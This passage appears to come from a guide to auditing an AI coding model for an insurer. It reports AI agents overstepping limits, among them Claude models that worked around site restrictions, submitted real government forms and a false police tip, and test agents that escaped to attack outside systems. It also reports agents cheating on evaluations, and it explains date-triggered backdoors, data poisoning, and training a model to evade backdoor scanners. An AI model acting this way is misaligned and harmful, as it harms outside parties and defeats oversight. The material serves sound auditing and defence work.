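With the list, the company can see at once that it is affected if someone discovers a backdoor in the base model next year. But the list is only the company's claim, and Sharif notes that the two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's lineage without cryptographic proof. The auditor should compare the list with the training logs, ask about anything that appears in only one of them, and recompute the hashes of the stored datasets. For the base model, the company can list only what the original publisher disclosed about the data, which may be very little.

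IBM has proposed a broader set of requirements, called the AI Baseline. *IBM's Open Source AI Security Baseline Framework* (Le Hors and Leist) describes it as a minimum for open-source AI projects that varies with a project's maturity and risk. It builds on an OpenSSF baseline for open-source software in general and draws on IBM's practice with its own Granite models, which IBM signs using OpenSSF's tools. Anyone may reuse the AI Baseline, but so far it is one company's proposal, which IBM is considering handing to a body such as OpenSSF if enough people are interested. OWASP's verification standard also has chapters on training data and the model supply chain, so auditors already have a choice of criteria.

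### How little poison is enough

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns. An attacker can use it to plant a backdoor and choose the trigger that activates it. People with direct access to the weights can also plant backdoors without changing the training data.

*SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that should worry the insurer. Researchers fine-tuned AI agents on pairs of conversations that were identical, except that one had a 2026 system date and an extra command that sent data to an outsider. When the date was in 2026, the agent gave the user its normal reply but also leaked the data. Testing the agent with a 2025 date would have revealed nothing wrong.

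Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, that poisoning took about the same number of documents in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained 72 models, adding 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison, but 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

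The backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted only made models produce gibberish, which is a nuisance rather than a security breach, and they did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested this on agents that write computer commands. Backdoors planted in the initial training of models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters survived three further stages of clean training. However, the poison made up 0.1% of the data, a far larger share than in the earlier experiment, and one of the two ways of writing the poisoned examples worked much less well than the other. Together, the results make it plausible that a small amount of poisoned data could create a lasting and harmful backdoor, but neither experiment demonstrated this.

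Poisoning the fine-tuning data is a more direct way to plant a backdoor. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests when they contained a trigger phrase and refuse them otherwise. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. If the coding model had such a backdoor, a criminal who knew the phrase could get exploits almost whenever they wanted, while the insurer's testers measured a bypass rate well below 5%.

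### Searching for a backdoor

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, spent several years on methods for finding backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but becomes much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion runs the model and works backwards from bad behaviour to the input that causes it. It takes more computing power, but did better as models grew. Reese and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for today's large language models, and they found no way to be certain that a backdoor has been removed.

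Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, shows both the promise and the weakness of weight analysis. The method needs the suspect model, the base model it came from and about five clean fine-tuned versions of that base. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's, then measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning, so the method compares each score with the clean models:

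**standard score = (token's score in suspect − average score in clean models) ÷ standard deviation in clean models**

Across two small models, the method ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar then attacked the method by adding a penalty during training that kept the trigger's score low. This defeated the method every time, and the backdoor still worked perfectly. The experiments also provide little evidence about models with much more than a billion parameters.

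Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research behind a scanner for open-weight models. The scanner has to run the model, so the auditor should scan the files first and then use it in isolation. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains, the scanner tries to make the model repeat poisoned examples it has memorised, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them by their effect on the model's attention and output. According to Khilar, it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. The tests covered models of up to 14 billion parameters, so the results can't be used to certify a frontier model. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models trained to write insecure code, a task that bears directly on the insurer's case.

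A search may also find phrases that resemble the trigger but miss the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was the word "deployment" between two special characters. The search found phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of them activated the backdoor. An auditor should treat a cluster of similar phrases as a lead even if every phrase in it seems harmless.

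### Backdoors that no auditor can feasibly find

Better scanners may not solve the problem. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can hide some backdoors from any feasible test. They imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could then sell applicants a tiny change to their details that guarantees approval. A backdoor counts as undetectable if, for every test that runs in a practical amount of time:

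**|P(test flags backdoored model) − P(test flags clean model)| is negligible**

The first construction works on any classifier, but hides the backdoor only from auditors with black-box access. The trainer adds a component that changes the answer if the input contains a valid digital signature. Only someone with the secret key can make such a signature, so a tester could send requests for years without hitting on a valid signature. The proof assumes, as most cryptographers do, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. An auditor who can inspect the model might still notice the extra component.

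The second construction hides the backdoor even from an auditor who has all the weights and training data. It applies to a simple classifier that answers yes or no according to the sign of

**w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))**

where *x* is the input, training sets the *w* values, and the *g* and *b* values are random. The dishonest trainer chooses the *g* values so that adding a secret key to *x* shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. This reverses the sign of every term, so a no becomes a yes. To tell these *g* values from honest random ones, the auditor would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

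This proof covers networks with one hidden layer and a trainer who controls the random numbers. It doesn't cover large language models, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the hidden backdoor would survive further training. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also found in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key could achieve as much as someone with it, or more. Their own backdoor works in deep networks and gives its owner a provable advantage, and even unlimited computing power would barely help an auditor detect it. But it requires a first layer of random numbers that training never changes, and developers don't normally build language models that way.

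An attacker who can only poison data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, which show what should trigger the backdoor. If the model can learn the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, attackers installed a learnable rule with 86 to 94% accuracy and defenders recovered it with 85 to 93%. Neither did better than chance when the rule was too hard to learn. This is reassuring after an incident, when investigators have examples of the trigger, but an auditor examining a new model usually has none.

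The model's origin therefore affects how useful a search for backdoors is. A supplier who trained the base model had full control of its weights and random numbers and could have used the cryptographic methods, but a stranger who slips documents into public training data can't. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest requiring proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure with random numbers from a trustworthy source. That is impractical for a model someone has already downloaded, so the insurer has to decide whether it trusts the supplier.

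### What to write after a clean scan

If every check comes back clean, the auditor of the coding model might honestly write:

*On 1 December 2026, ModelAudit found no unsafe loading code of the kinds it checks for in the files with the hashes listed below. The base model's signature is valid and belongs to its stated publisher. The bill of materials matches the training logs we saw. A search for backdoors found no trigger, but the method has not been validated on models of this size and may miss one designed to evade it.*

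The auditor should also give the version and settings of each tool. Clean results from any number of scanners would not justify the claim that the model is free of malware and backdoors.

The clean search for backdoors is weaker evidence if the attacker may have trained the model to evade the scanner. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of models from similar suppliers contain a backdoor, and that the scanner catches 36 in 41 of them with no false alarms. A clean result then lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%. If the attacker trained the model to evade that scanner, the detection rate could be close to zero, and the probability would stay at about 1%. The insurer should use the higher figure for any supplier with the skill and motive to hide a backdoor.

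## Testing safeguards and dangerous capabilities with open tools

After checking the files, the insurer's auditor can start sending requests to the coding model. Tests of a running model show whether a criminal can get past the safeguards and how much the model could help one who did.

Each answer affects how to interpret the other. Suppose testers who attack the product get a working exploit for 4 of the 100 private targets, just inside the 5% limit. If the model can exploit 80 of the targets with its refusals and filters off, the safeguards blocked 76 of those 80. If it can exploit only 6, the safeguards blocked 2, and the company passed mainly because its model is bad at hacking. A successor that could exploit 80 targets, with safeguards that failed at the same rate, would give criminals exploits for about 53.

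### OWASP's 32 test cases

Version 1.0 of the *AI Testing Guide*, which OWASP published in November 2025, contains 32 test cases in four layers:

- **Application (14 cases):** for example prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data and agents that exceed their limits.
- **Model (7 cases):** for example inputs designed to cause errors, and poisoned training sets.
- **Infrastructure (6 cases):** for example tampering with the supply chain, and theft of the model during development.
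- **Data (5 cases):** for example exposure of training data, and whether people consented to its use.

Each case has a code and a title, such as "AITG-APP-01: Testing for Prompt Injection", and contributors have a template for writing new ones. Readers can look up a test if the audit report cites its code and the guide's version. Some cases, such as those on biased content and explainability, have little to do with break-ins, so the insurer's auditor would leave them out and list them as untested. The guide mostly catalogues ways an AI system can fail or an attacker can abuse it, so the auditor needs other tests to measure how skilled the model is at hacking.

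In a prompt injection, an attacker gives the model manipulative instructions, either directly or inside something it reads, such as a web page. OWASP's *AI security testing*, which belongs to a separate project called the AI Exchange, describes a full test for this threat. For the coding agent, with invented details, it might go as follows:

1. **Objective.** The auditor wants to know whether text planted in a customer's project can make the agent send a password to an outsider.
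2. **Attacks.** The auditor collects known injection attempts from a public collection, checks that they cover the main strategies, and sets aside any whose success would do no real harm.
3. **Tailoring.** The auditor rewrites the rest for an agent that reads project files and runs commands.
4. **Detection.** The auditor puts a fake password in the project and watches for it in outgoing traffic, because the agent's written answer may not mention the leak.
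5. **Delivery.** The attack text reaches the agent in a project file, as a real attacker's would, with the same filters and permissions that customers have.
6. **Repetition.** The auditor varies the wording and format, and runs each version several times.
7. **Result.** The fake password leaves the machine in 3 of 200 runs.

OWASP advises auditors to assume that attackers know the attack, and not to dismiss a rare result if the harm would be serious, so the agent fails even at a rate of 1.5%. It could still pass if the leak set off an alert and the company cancelled the password before anyone used it. The auditor runs the test again after a repair.

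The verdict depends on how much harm the client will accept, so the scope statement needs a limit for injections as well as exploits.

OWASP also recommends testing an agent's tools without the model, by sending forbidden commands directly to the software that is supposed to block them. If the only thing stopping the agent from deleting files is a sentence in its standing instructions, an injected instruction may override that sentence.

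### Attacking the safeguards

In the safeguard test, testers act as the ordinary criminal described in the scope statement and spend up to a day on each target, using the product as sold. The main decisions are how long each attack lasts, how the testers adapt and what counts as success.

Testing only single requests would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. OWASP warns that a model's resistance to one request does not predict its behaviour in a long conversation, and that a limit that holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth. Testers should therefore be free to rephrase a request, split it up, build towards it gradually, and start again from a new account.

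Refusal rates are also a poor measure of success. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic argued this in November 2026. A model may refuse and then give most of the answer a few turns later, or it may agree and write code that doesn't work. For the coding model, the auditor can avoid both errors by running the code against a copy of the target and counting only the exploits that gain entry.

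Testers also have to decide how far to rely on a fixed list of attacks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company uses fixed tests to compare successive models and find old faults that have returned. OpenAI also gives AI agents a lot of computing power to look for misbehaviour, and the agents change their approach after each response. When they find something new, OpenAI checks it and turns it into a fixed test. OpenAI uses these methods to study models' own misconduct, but they also suit bypass tests. A fixed list lets the auditor compare one version of a model with the next, while adaptive attacks give a better idea of what a criminal could achieve.

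The adaptive part of the testing can be automated. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, against the best-defended systems. A criminal of ordinary skill may soon be able to use something similar, so an auditor who forbids automation should explain why a criminal would not use it.

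The auditor should record how many hours, requests and accounts each successful attack took. If the company suspended a tester's account after twenty attempts, the suspension was a working safeguard, and a report that counts only refusals would omit it.

### What four open tools automate

Auditors rarely have to write all this software themselves. AISI released its Inspect framework as open source in April 2024 and has since added tools for isolating agents and searching their transcripts. NVIDIA released garak, Microsoft released PyRIT and Anthropic released Petri.

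| Tool | Released by | Best suited to | What it automates | What it leaves to the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | Capability tests | Running tasks, giving the model tools, scoring and logging each attempt | Which tasks to use, how much budget to allow, whether the scoring is right |
| garak | NVIDIA | A first scan for known weaknesses | Sending a library of known attacks and checking the replies for signs of success | Whether a flagged reply is harmful, and any attack outside the library |
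| PyRIT | Microsoft | Bypass campaigns | Rewording requests, continuing an attack over many turns, scoring the replies | The goal and strategy of the attack, and what counts as success |
| Petri | Anthropic | Searching for unintended behaviour | Having one model act out scenarios with the audited model and another score the transcripts | Which scenarios to try, and whether they are realistic |

For the insurer, the auditor could use Inspect for the capability count and PyRIT to help the people attacking the safeguards. A garak scan needs few enough resources to repeat after every update. The scope statement excludes accidents, so Petri would be more useful in a separate audit of them.

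The tools overlap, so an auditor could build a bypass test in Inspect or add new attacks to garak. The choice of tool probably matters less than the choice of tasks and how carefully the answers are scored. Some harmful answers contain no telltale phrase, so the tools often use a second AI model to judge answers. The auditor should read a random sample of the judge model's decisions, including attempts it marked as failures, and publish how often a human disagreed.

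None of the tools provides a pass mark or shows whether a test resembles the threat the insurer is concerned about. Even a long garak report with no red entries shows only that the attacks in its library failed under the chosen settings. Open-source projects can also change quickly or pass to new maintainers, so an auditor should check who currently maintains the tool and record the exact version used.

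### Making sure that a weak score means a weak model

A model that exploits few targets in the capability test may lack skill, or the tester may have given it a broken tool, a vague instruction or too little computing power. Capability elicitation means drawing out the model's best performance, so that these other explanations become unlikely.

The auditor first confirms that a known solution works on every target from inside the test environment, because a model's failure on a target that nobody can exploit is not evidence about its ability. The auditor then improves the instructions, tools and harness on a separate set of practice targets. Adjusting them on the 100 scored targets would amount to giving the model hints.

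Next, the auditor sets a token limit. A low limit can make a model look less capable than it is, so the auditor raises it until the model stops solving more targets. AISI found in 2026 that these limits also affect how fast frontier models appear to improve, so audits with different limits are hard to compare. If the money runs out while the score is still rising, the auditor should say so in the report.

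The auditor must also decide in advance how to count repeated attempts. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the OpenAI model solved 20 of 22 short tasks at least once and averaged 59% on tests of a full attack from start to finish. Counting tasks solved at least once is suitable for modeling a criminal who can keep trying and can tell when an exploit works, but an average is better if the criminal gets only one chance before the victim notices.

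Reading the failed attempts is tedious, but it can change the conclusion. Suppose the coding model exploits 38 of the 100 targets. The auditor reads the other 62 transcripts and finds that the model ran out of tokens on 20, a tool crashed on 9 and leftover refusals spoiled 5. The model had a fair chance and failed on only 28. With a working setup, it could exploit anywhere from 38 to 72 targets, so the auditor should fix the setup and repeat the 34 spoiled attempts before reporting a number.

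Evaluators also need to read the transcripts of successful runs, because an agent can succeed by cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that passes a test by finding the answer file has shown some skill, but the test was meant to measure a different one.

Labels such as "easy" and "hard" may also cause errors. Irregular also tested whether models could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium and 17% of the hard, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither solved any in the "elite" class. For both models, the hard challenges were apparently no harder than the medium ones, so an auditor can't assume that a model that fails on medium targets will fail on hard ones.

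This work is expensive and sometimes unnecessary. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's evaluation institute recommends starting with light tests to see whether there is any sign worth pursuing. If the coding model exploits 85 targets in a light first run, the insurer already knows that the model has substantial capabilities for the safeguards to block. Only a low score requires the full testing, because it could be falsely reassuring.

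### The UK institute's hardest cyber range

Public hacking challenges, including benchmarks such as Cybench, usually pose one contained problem at a time. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute moved beyond adapting such challenges because they lacked realism and complexity and poorly represented defenders' monitoring. The institute instead built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to attack in many steps.

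In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that involves a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then worked for five months with the security company SpecterOps on a much harder range, Zero Energy, and expected no model released in 2026 to complete it.

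According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, both OpenAI models solved the range without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, after an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

The cyber range Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and attack-detection software on each machine. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted weak path for the models to find. The models started without login details and had to take control of the research network's Windows systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the models, given only that objective, formed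 hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. These sums are very small compared with the $500,000 loss per break-in that the insurer assumes. Even if only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the criminal would pay about $17,000 in model fees per success.

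However, several conditions made the attack easier than a real one:

- The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not describe what a customer could get from them.
- No security team, human or AI, was watching the network or responding to alarms.
- A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it worked badly in the simulation.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
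- A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the range.

The router mistake matters most for interpreting the result. An attacker was supposed to compromise the machines facing the outside world before reaching the protected ones, but the mistake let the models skip that stage. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the institute as saying they began from "a position of assumed compromise". The mistake did not make the range easy, since the models still had no passwords and GPT-5.6 Sol failed, presumably with the same opening available. But the test provides little evidence about whether either Astra model could have got in from outside. The institute plans to test the inside and outside starting positions separately in the next version.

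The mistake also bears on OpenAI's safety rating. Under the company's framework, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability is to devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. The institute thinks its results support a Critical rating for both models. The results support most of that description well, but they are weaker evidence that the models can carry out a whole attack, because the models skipped the first part.

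Other test conditions probably limited the models' performance. The institute gave them no internet access, and Help Net Security notes that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide might have improved the results. The institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which the insurer needs to know to estimate the risk.

Peter Haigh, a deputy technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, and he expects open-weight models to have comparable skills during 2027. If he is right, an insurer should be careful about how much credit it gives the coding company for strong safeguards,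 because criminals will be able to download a similarly skilled model without safeguards.

### Why tests need containment

A capability test may take a skilled model that doesn't refuse requests, give it tools for breaking into computers and instruct it to succeed. Containment means keeping that agent's actions inside the test. In July 2026, agents that broke out of an OpenAI test attacked Hugging Face, but much more ordinary tests can also affect outsiders.

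On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified the agencies.

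Most of the models were trying to finish a task. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server, and used the flaw to run the calculations there. An unreleased model submitted a real government form when its practice copy failed to load or it closed the copy by accident. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

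On 18 July, the same model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It had instructions not to log in or share personal information, but none about submitting forms. The police marked the tip as spam. According to the police, Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September.

These cases show that auditors can't rely on written instructions to contain a model, because the model may misunderstand them or meet a situation they don't cover. Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which is more dependable than adding prohibitions to the instructions. Someone also has to read the logs soon after each run.

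Outside evaluators have made similar mistakes. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that AISI gave agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters for a cyber test. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. In four other cases, Anthropic's models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them, and they attacked real systems. The same outside partner had built the tests in all four cases, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports. An insurer that commissions an audit could therefore cause the kind of loss it covers, so the contract should state who pays.

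For the coding model, the auditor should run the 100 targets on a network with no route to the internet, and use invented company names and fake credentials that don't work outside it. Before any agent enters, a person should try to reach outside systems from inside the test, because even specialists can easily miss configuration errors. When AISI used frontier models to search its own cloud systems, it found a flaw that would have let attackers impersonate other users.

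A second barrier should stop an escape in progress. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects when a model is aggressively probing its environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. The program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The auditor also needs a list of people to call. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that the US government has required AI companies since October to notify the affected parties after such incidents.

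Containment makes a test less realistic. An agent cut off from the internet cannot look up documentation, so its score may be too low, and a capable model may detect that the websites are fake and behave differently. The auditor can reduce the first problem by storing copies of manuals and software packages inside the test environment. For a model that can already break into hardened networks, containment is worth some loss of realism.

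### What to publish and what to hold back

An open protocol has to let outsiders check the auditor's work without revealing the test to the company in advance or giving attacks to criminals. According to AISI's summary, Canada's AI safety institute recommends maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and method, with "selective disclosure" of sensitive material. Auditors can sort their material into three groups.

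The auditor should publish its method, including how it chose the targets, the tools and budget, the scoring rules, the test conditions and anything that went wrong. A company could use this information to prepare, but if it does so by making its model refuse to write any kind of exploit, customers and insurers benefit. If the institute had announced only that two models won 23 runs out of 23 in the Zero Energy test, outsiders could not have allowed for the router mistake.

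Publishing an agent's instructions also helps outsiders judge its behavior. After its July incident, the institute released some of the prompts it had given its agents. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, could conclude from them that the agents had gone beyond their assignment but "didn't actually break any explicit prohibitions", as quoted in *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This distinction matters when deciding whether the model or the instructions were at fault.

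**The test items should stay private while they are in use.** A company that has the 100 targets can train its model to refuse those and little else, which would make a pass meaningless. Secrecy does have a serious drawback, since outsiders cannot find broken targets, repeat the test or check that the auditor did not choose easy ones. It is also hard to maintain, because every item the auditor sends through the company's API reaches the company's servers. The contract should forbid the company from keeping the test traffic or training on it, and the auditor should still replace the items regularly.

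The auditor can restore much of the transparency lost by keeping test targets secret. It can publish a few sample targets, let a second expert inspect the rest, and publish a hash of the whole set before testing starts. After retiring the targets, the auditor releases them, and anyone can use the hash to confirm that they are the ones used in the audit.

**Hazardous detail should go only to people who can help fix the problem.** This includes requests that reliably defeat the safeguards and exploits for unrepaired flaws. Some security researchers would object that companies repair faults faster under public pressure, and that other developers need the details because their models may share the weakness. Those are good reasons to set deadlines and warn other developers privately, but they do not justify publishing a working bypass that any criminal could copy immediately.

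The public report can still state how many bypasses the testers found, how much effort each took, how serious the results were and when the auditor told the company. Ordinary software flaws are usually safe to describe once users have installed a fix, but a bypass may never be completely fixed. The auditor should therefore set a date to review whether the details should stay secret, instead of promising to release them automatically. The insurer's expert, who can see the full report, should check that both versions give the same number of successes.

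## Turning test results into estimates with stated uncertainty

Testers who attacked the coding model got a working exploit for 4 of the 100 private targets. The company claimed they would succeed on at most 5% of the targets in the test set, so the model passes. But criminals will attack other targets, and the insurer wants to know how often they would succeed on those. On another 100 targets of the same kind, the same testers might get 2 exploits or 8.

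*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy". Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is its performance across the wider population of similar questions. The insurer's premium depends on generalized accuracy, whereas the company's claim is about benchmark accuracy.

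### From counts to a range

Suppose that each test is an independent draw from the wider population, and that the true bypass rate is *p*. The chance of seeing no bypass in *n* tests is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

**upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n**

If 300 tests produce no bypass, the upper bound on the bypass rate is about 1%. The auditor should report that figure instead of "0%", because a model with a true bypass rate of 0.5% would produce no bypass in 300 tests more than a fifth of the time.

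If there were some bypasses, the auditor calculates an upper bound, the rate at which that many or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. For 4 exploits in 100 targets, the upper bound is 8.9%. The coding model's observed rate of 4% is under the 5% limit, but the result does not show with 95% confidence that the rate on similar targets is below 5%. To show that with 100 targets, the testers would have to find no more than one exploit. The contract should therefore state whether the limit applies to the observed share or to the upper bound, because here the company passes only if it applies to the observed share.

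Stating a range also helps readers avoid making too much of a difference between two scores. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for a 95% range of 74% to 89%. Another model that scores 87 may be no better. If both models answered the same questions, the auditor can learn more by comparing their answers question by question than by checking whether the ranges overlap.

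A risk model needs more than an upper bound on the bypass rate, because multiplying several pessimistic bounds gives a total that is far too pessimistic. The auditor can supply a probability distribution instead. One simple method treats every bypass rate as equally likely before testing, then updates on the results. With *x* bypasses in *n* tests, this gives a beta distribution with parameters *x* + 1 and *n* − *x* + 1. For 4 bypasses in 100 tests, the mean is 4.9%, and there is a 90% chance that the rate lies between 2.0% and 8.8%.

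The starting assumption matters most when bypasses are rare. If 300 tests produce no bypasses, this method gives an average bypass rate of 0.33%, but another common starting assumption gives 0.17%. The auditor should always publish the raw counts so that the insurer's analysts can start from a different assumption.

### Tests that resemble each other

Now suppose that the 300 tests were really 30 attack templates with 10 variants each, and that the variants differ only in wording. A safeguard that stops one variant will probably stop the other nine, so those nine add little information. The effective sample size is the number of independent tests that would be equally informative:

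**effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)**

Here *m* is the number of variants per template, and *ρ* is the correlation between the results of variants of the same template, from 0 if they succeed or fail independently to 1 if they always give the same result. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 tests count as only about 55 independent ones (300 ÷ 5.5), and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5.3%.

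| Design, with a correlation of 0.5 | Tests run | Effective sample size | Upper bound if there are no bypasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 templates, 1 variant each | 300 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 60 templates, 5 variants each | 300 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 30 templates, 10 variants each | 300 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 30 templates, 100 variants each | 3,000 | 59 | 4.9% |

Writing new templates reduces the uncertainty a lot, but running ten times as many variants barely reduces it. Unfortunately, good templates take skilled people to write, while a program can generate variants with almost no effort.

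The formula is an approximation, and it is rather conservative when there are no bypasses. A fuller model, in which each template has its own bypass rate drawn from a beta distribution, gives a bound of about 3.4% for the 30 templates. Both figures are several times the 1% bound obtained by treating the 300 tests as independent.

If every test had the same result, the auditor can't estimate the correlation from them and has to use a value from an earlier model on which some variants worked, or give the bound for several values. At a correlation of 1, the 300 tests count as 30 and the bound is 9.5%.

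Repeated runs of the same question raise the same problem. Keller and colleagues analyse it with generalised linear mixed models, which jointly estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. They tested 22 language models on three public benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, the models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of tasks, reading simple tables and spotting invalid logic. On the table tasks, they were fairly consistent on any one question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the logic tasks, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question. An auditor would therefore learn less from repeating a table question than from repeating a logic question. Mixed models often give narrower uncertainty ranges than simple averages do, but they rely on more assumptions.

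A score can also be very stable and still be of little use to the insurer. *SimpleAudit*, an open tool from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, fixes the scenarios, the judge and the number of reruns by default. Its developers report that scores settle to within about one point out of 100 by the tenth run. But its general safety pack has only eight scenarios, and repeating them does not show how a model would behave in others.

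### Correcting for a judge that makes mistakes

The auditor can check an exploit by running it. For a phishing email or a plan of attack, an AI judge usually decides whether the answer is harmful, and it makes mistakes in both directions. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes. The flagged answers are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

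**flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)**

Rearranging this gives the corrected rate:

**true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 5% of answers as harmful, the true rate is (0.05 − 0.03) ÷ (0.90 − 0.03), or about 2.3%. In 1,000 answers, about 23 are harmful, and the judge flags 21 of them. It also flags 29 of the 977 harmless ones, so more than half of its flags are false alarms.

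The corrected rate depends heavily on specificity: it would be zero at 95% specificity and 4.5% at 99%. To measure specificity to within one percentage point, people would have to label about 1,100 harmless answers. Even then, if 50 of 1,000 answers were flagged, the estimated range for the true rate would be roughly 0.4% to 4.2%.

When harmful answers are rare, reading only the answers the judge flags takes much less work than reading them all. Here, people read the 50 flagged answers and remove the false alarms. The auditor then divides the 21 confirmed cases by the judge's 90% sensitivity, which again gives about 23 harmful answers. The judge's misses are harder to measure, because only about 2 of the 950 unflagged answers are harmful and a random sample would probably contain neither. A better method is to give the judge a set of harmful answers from earlier tests and count how many it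 flags.

A result with no flags also needs checking. A judge with 97% specificity should mistakenly flag about nine of 300 harmless answers, so if it flags none, the specificity estimate is probably wrong or the judge has stopped working.

These corrections assume that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on every model, but a new model may write in a style that leads to more mistakes. SimpleAudit's developers found that the judge's influence on scores largely cancels out when the same judge compares two models under matched conditions. An AI judge is therefore more reliable for comparing the safety of versions 4.1 and 4.2 of the coding model than for measuring how safe either one is.

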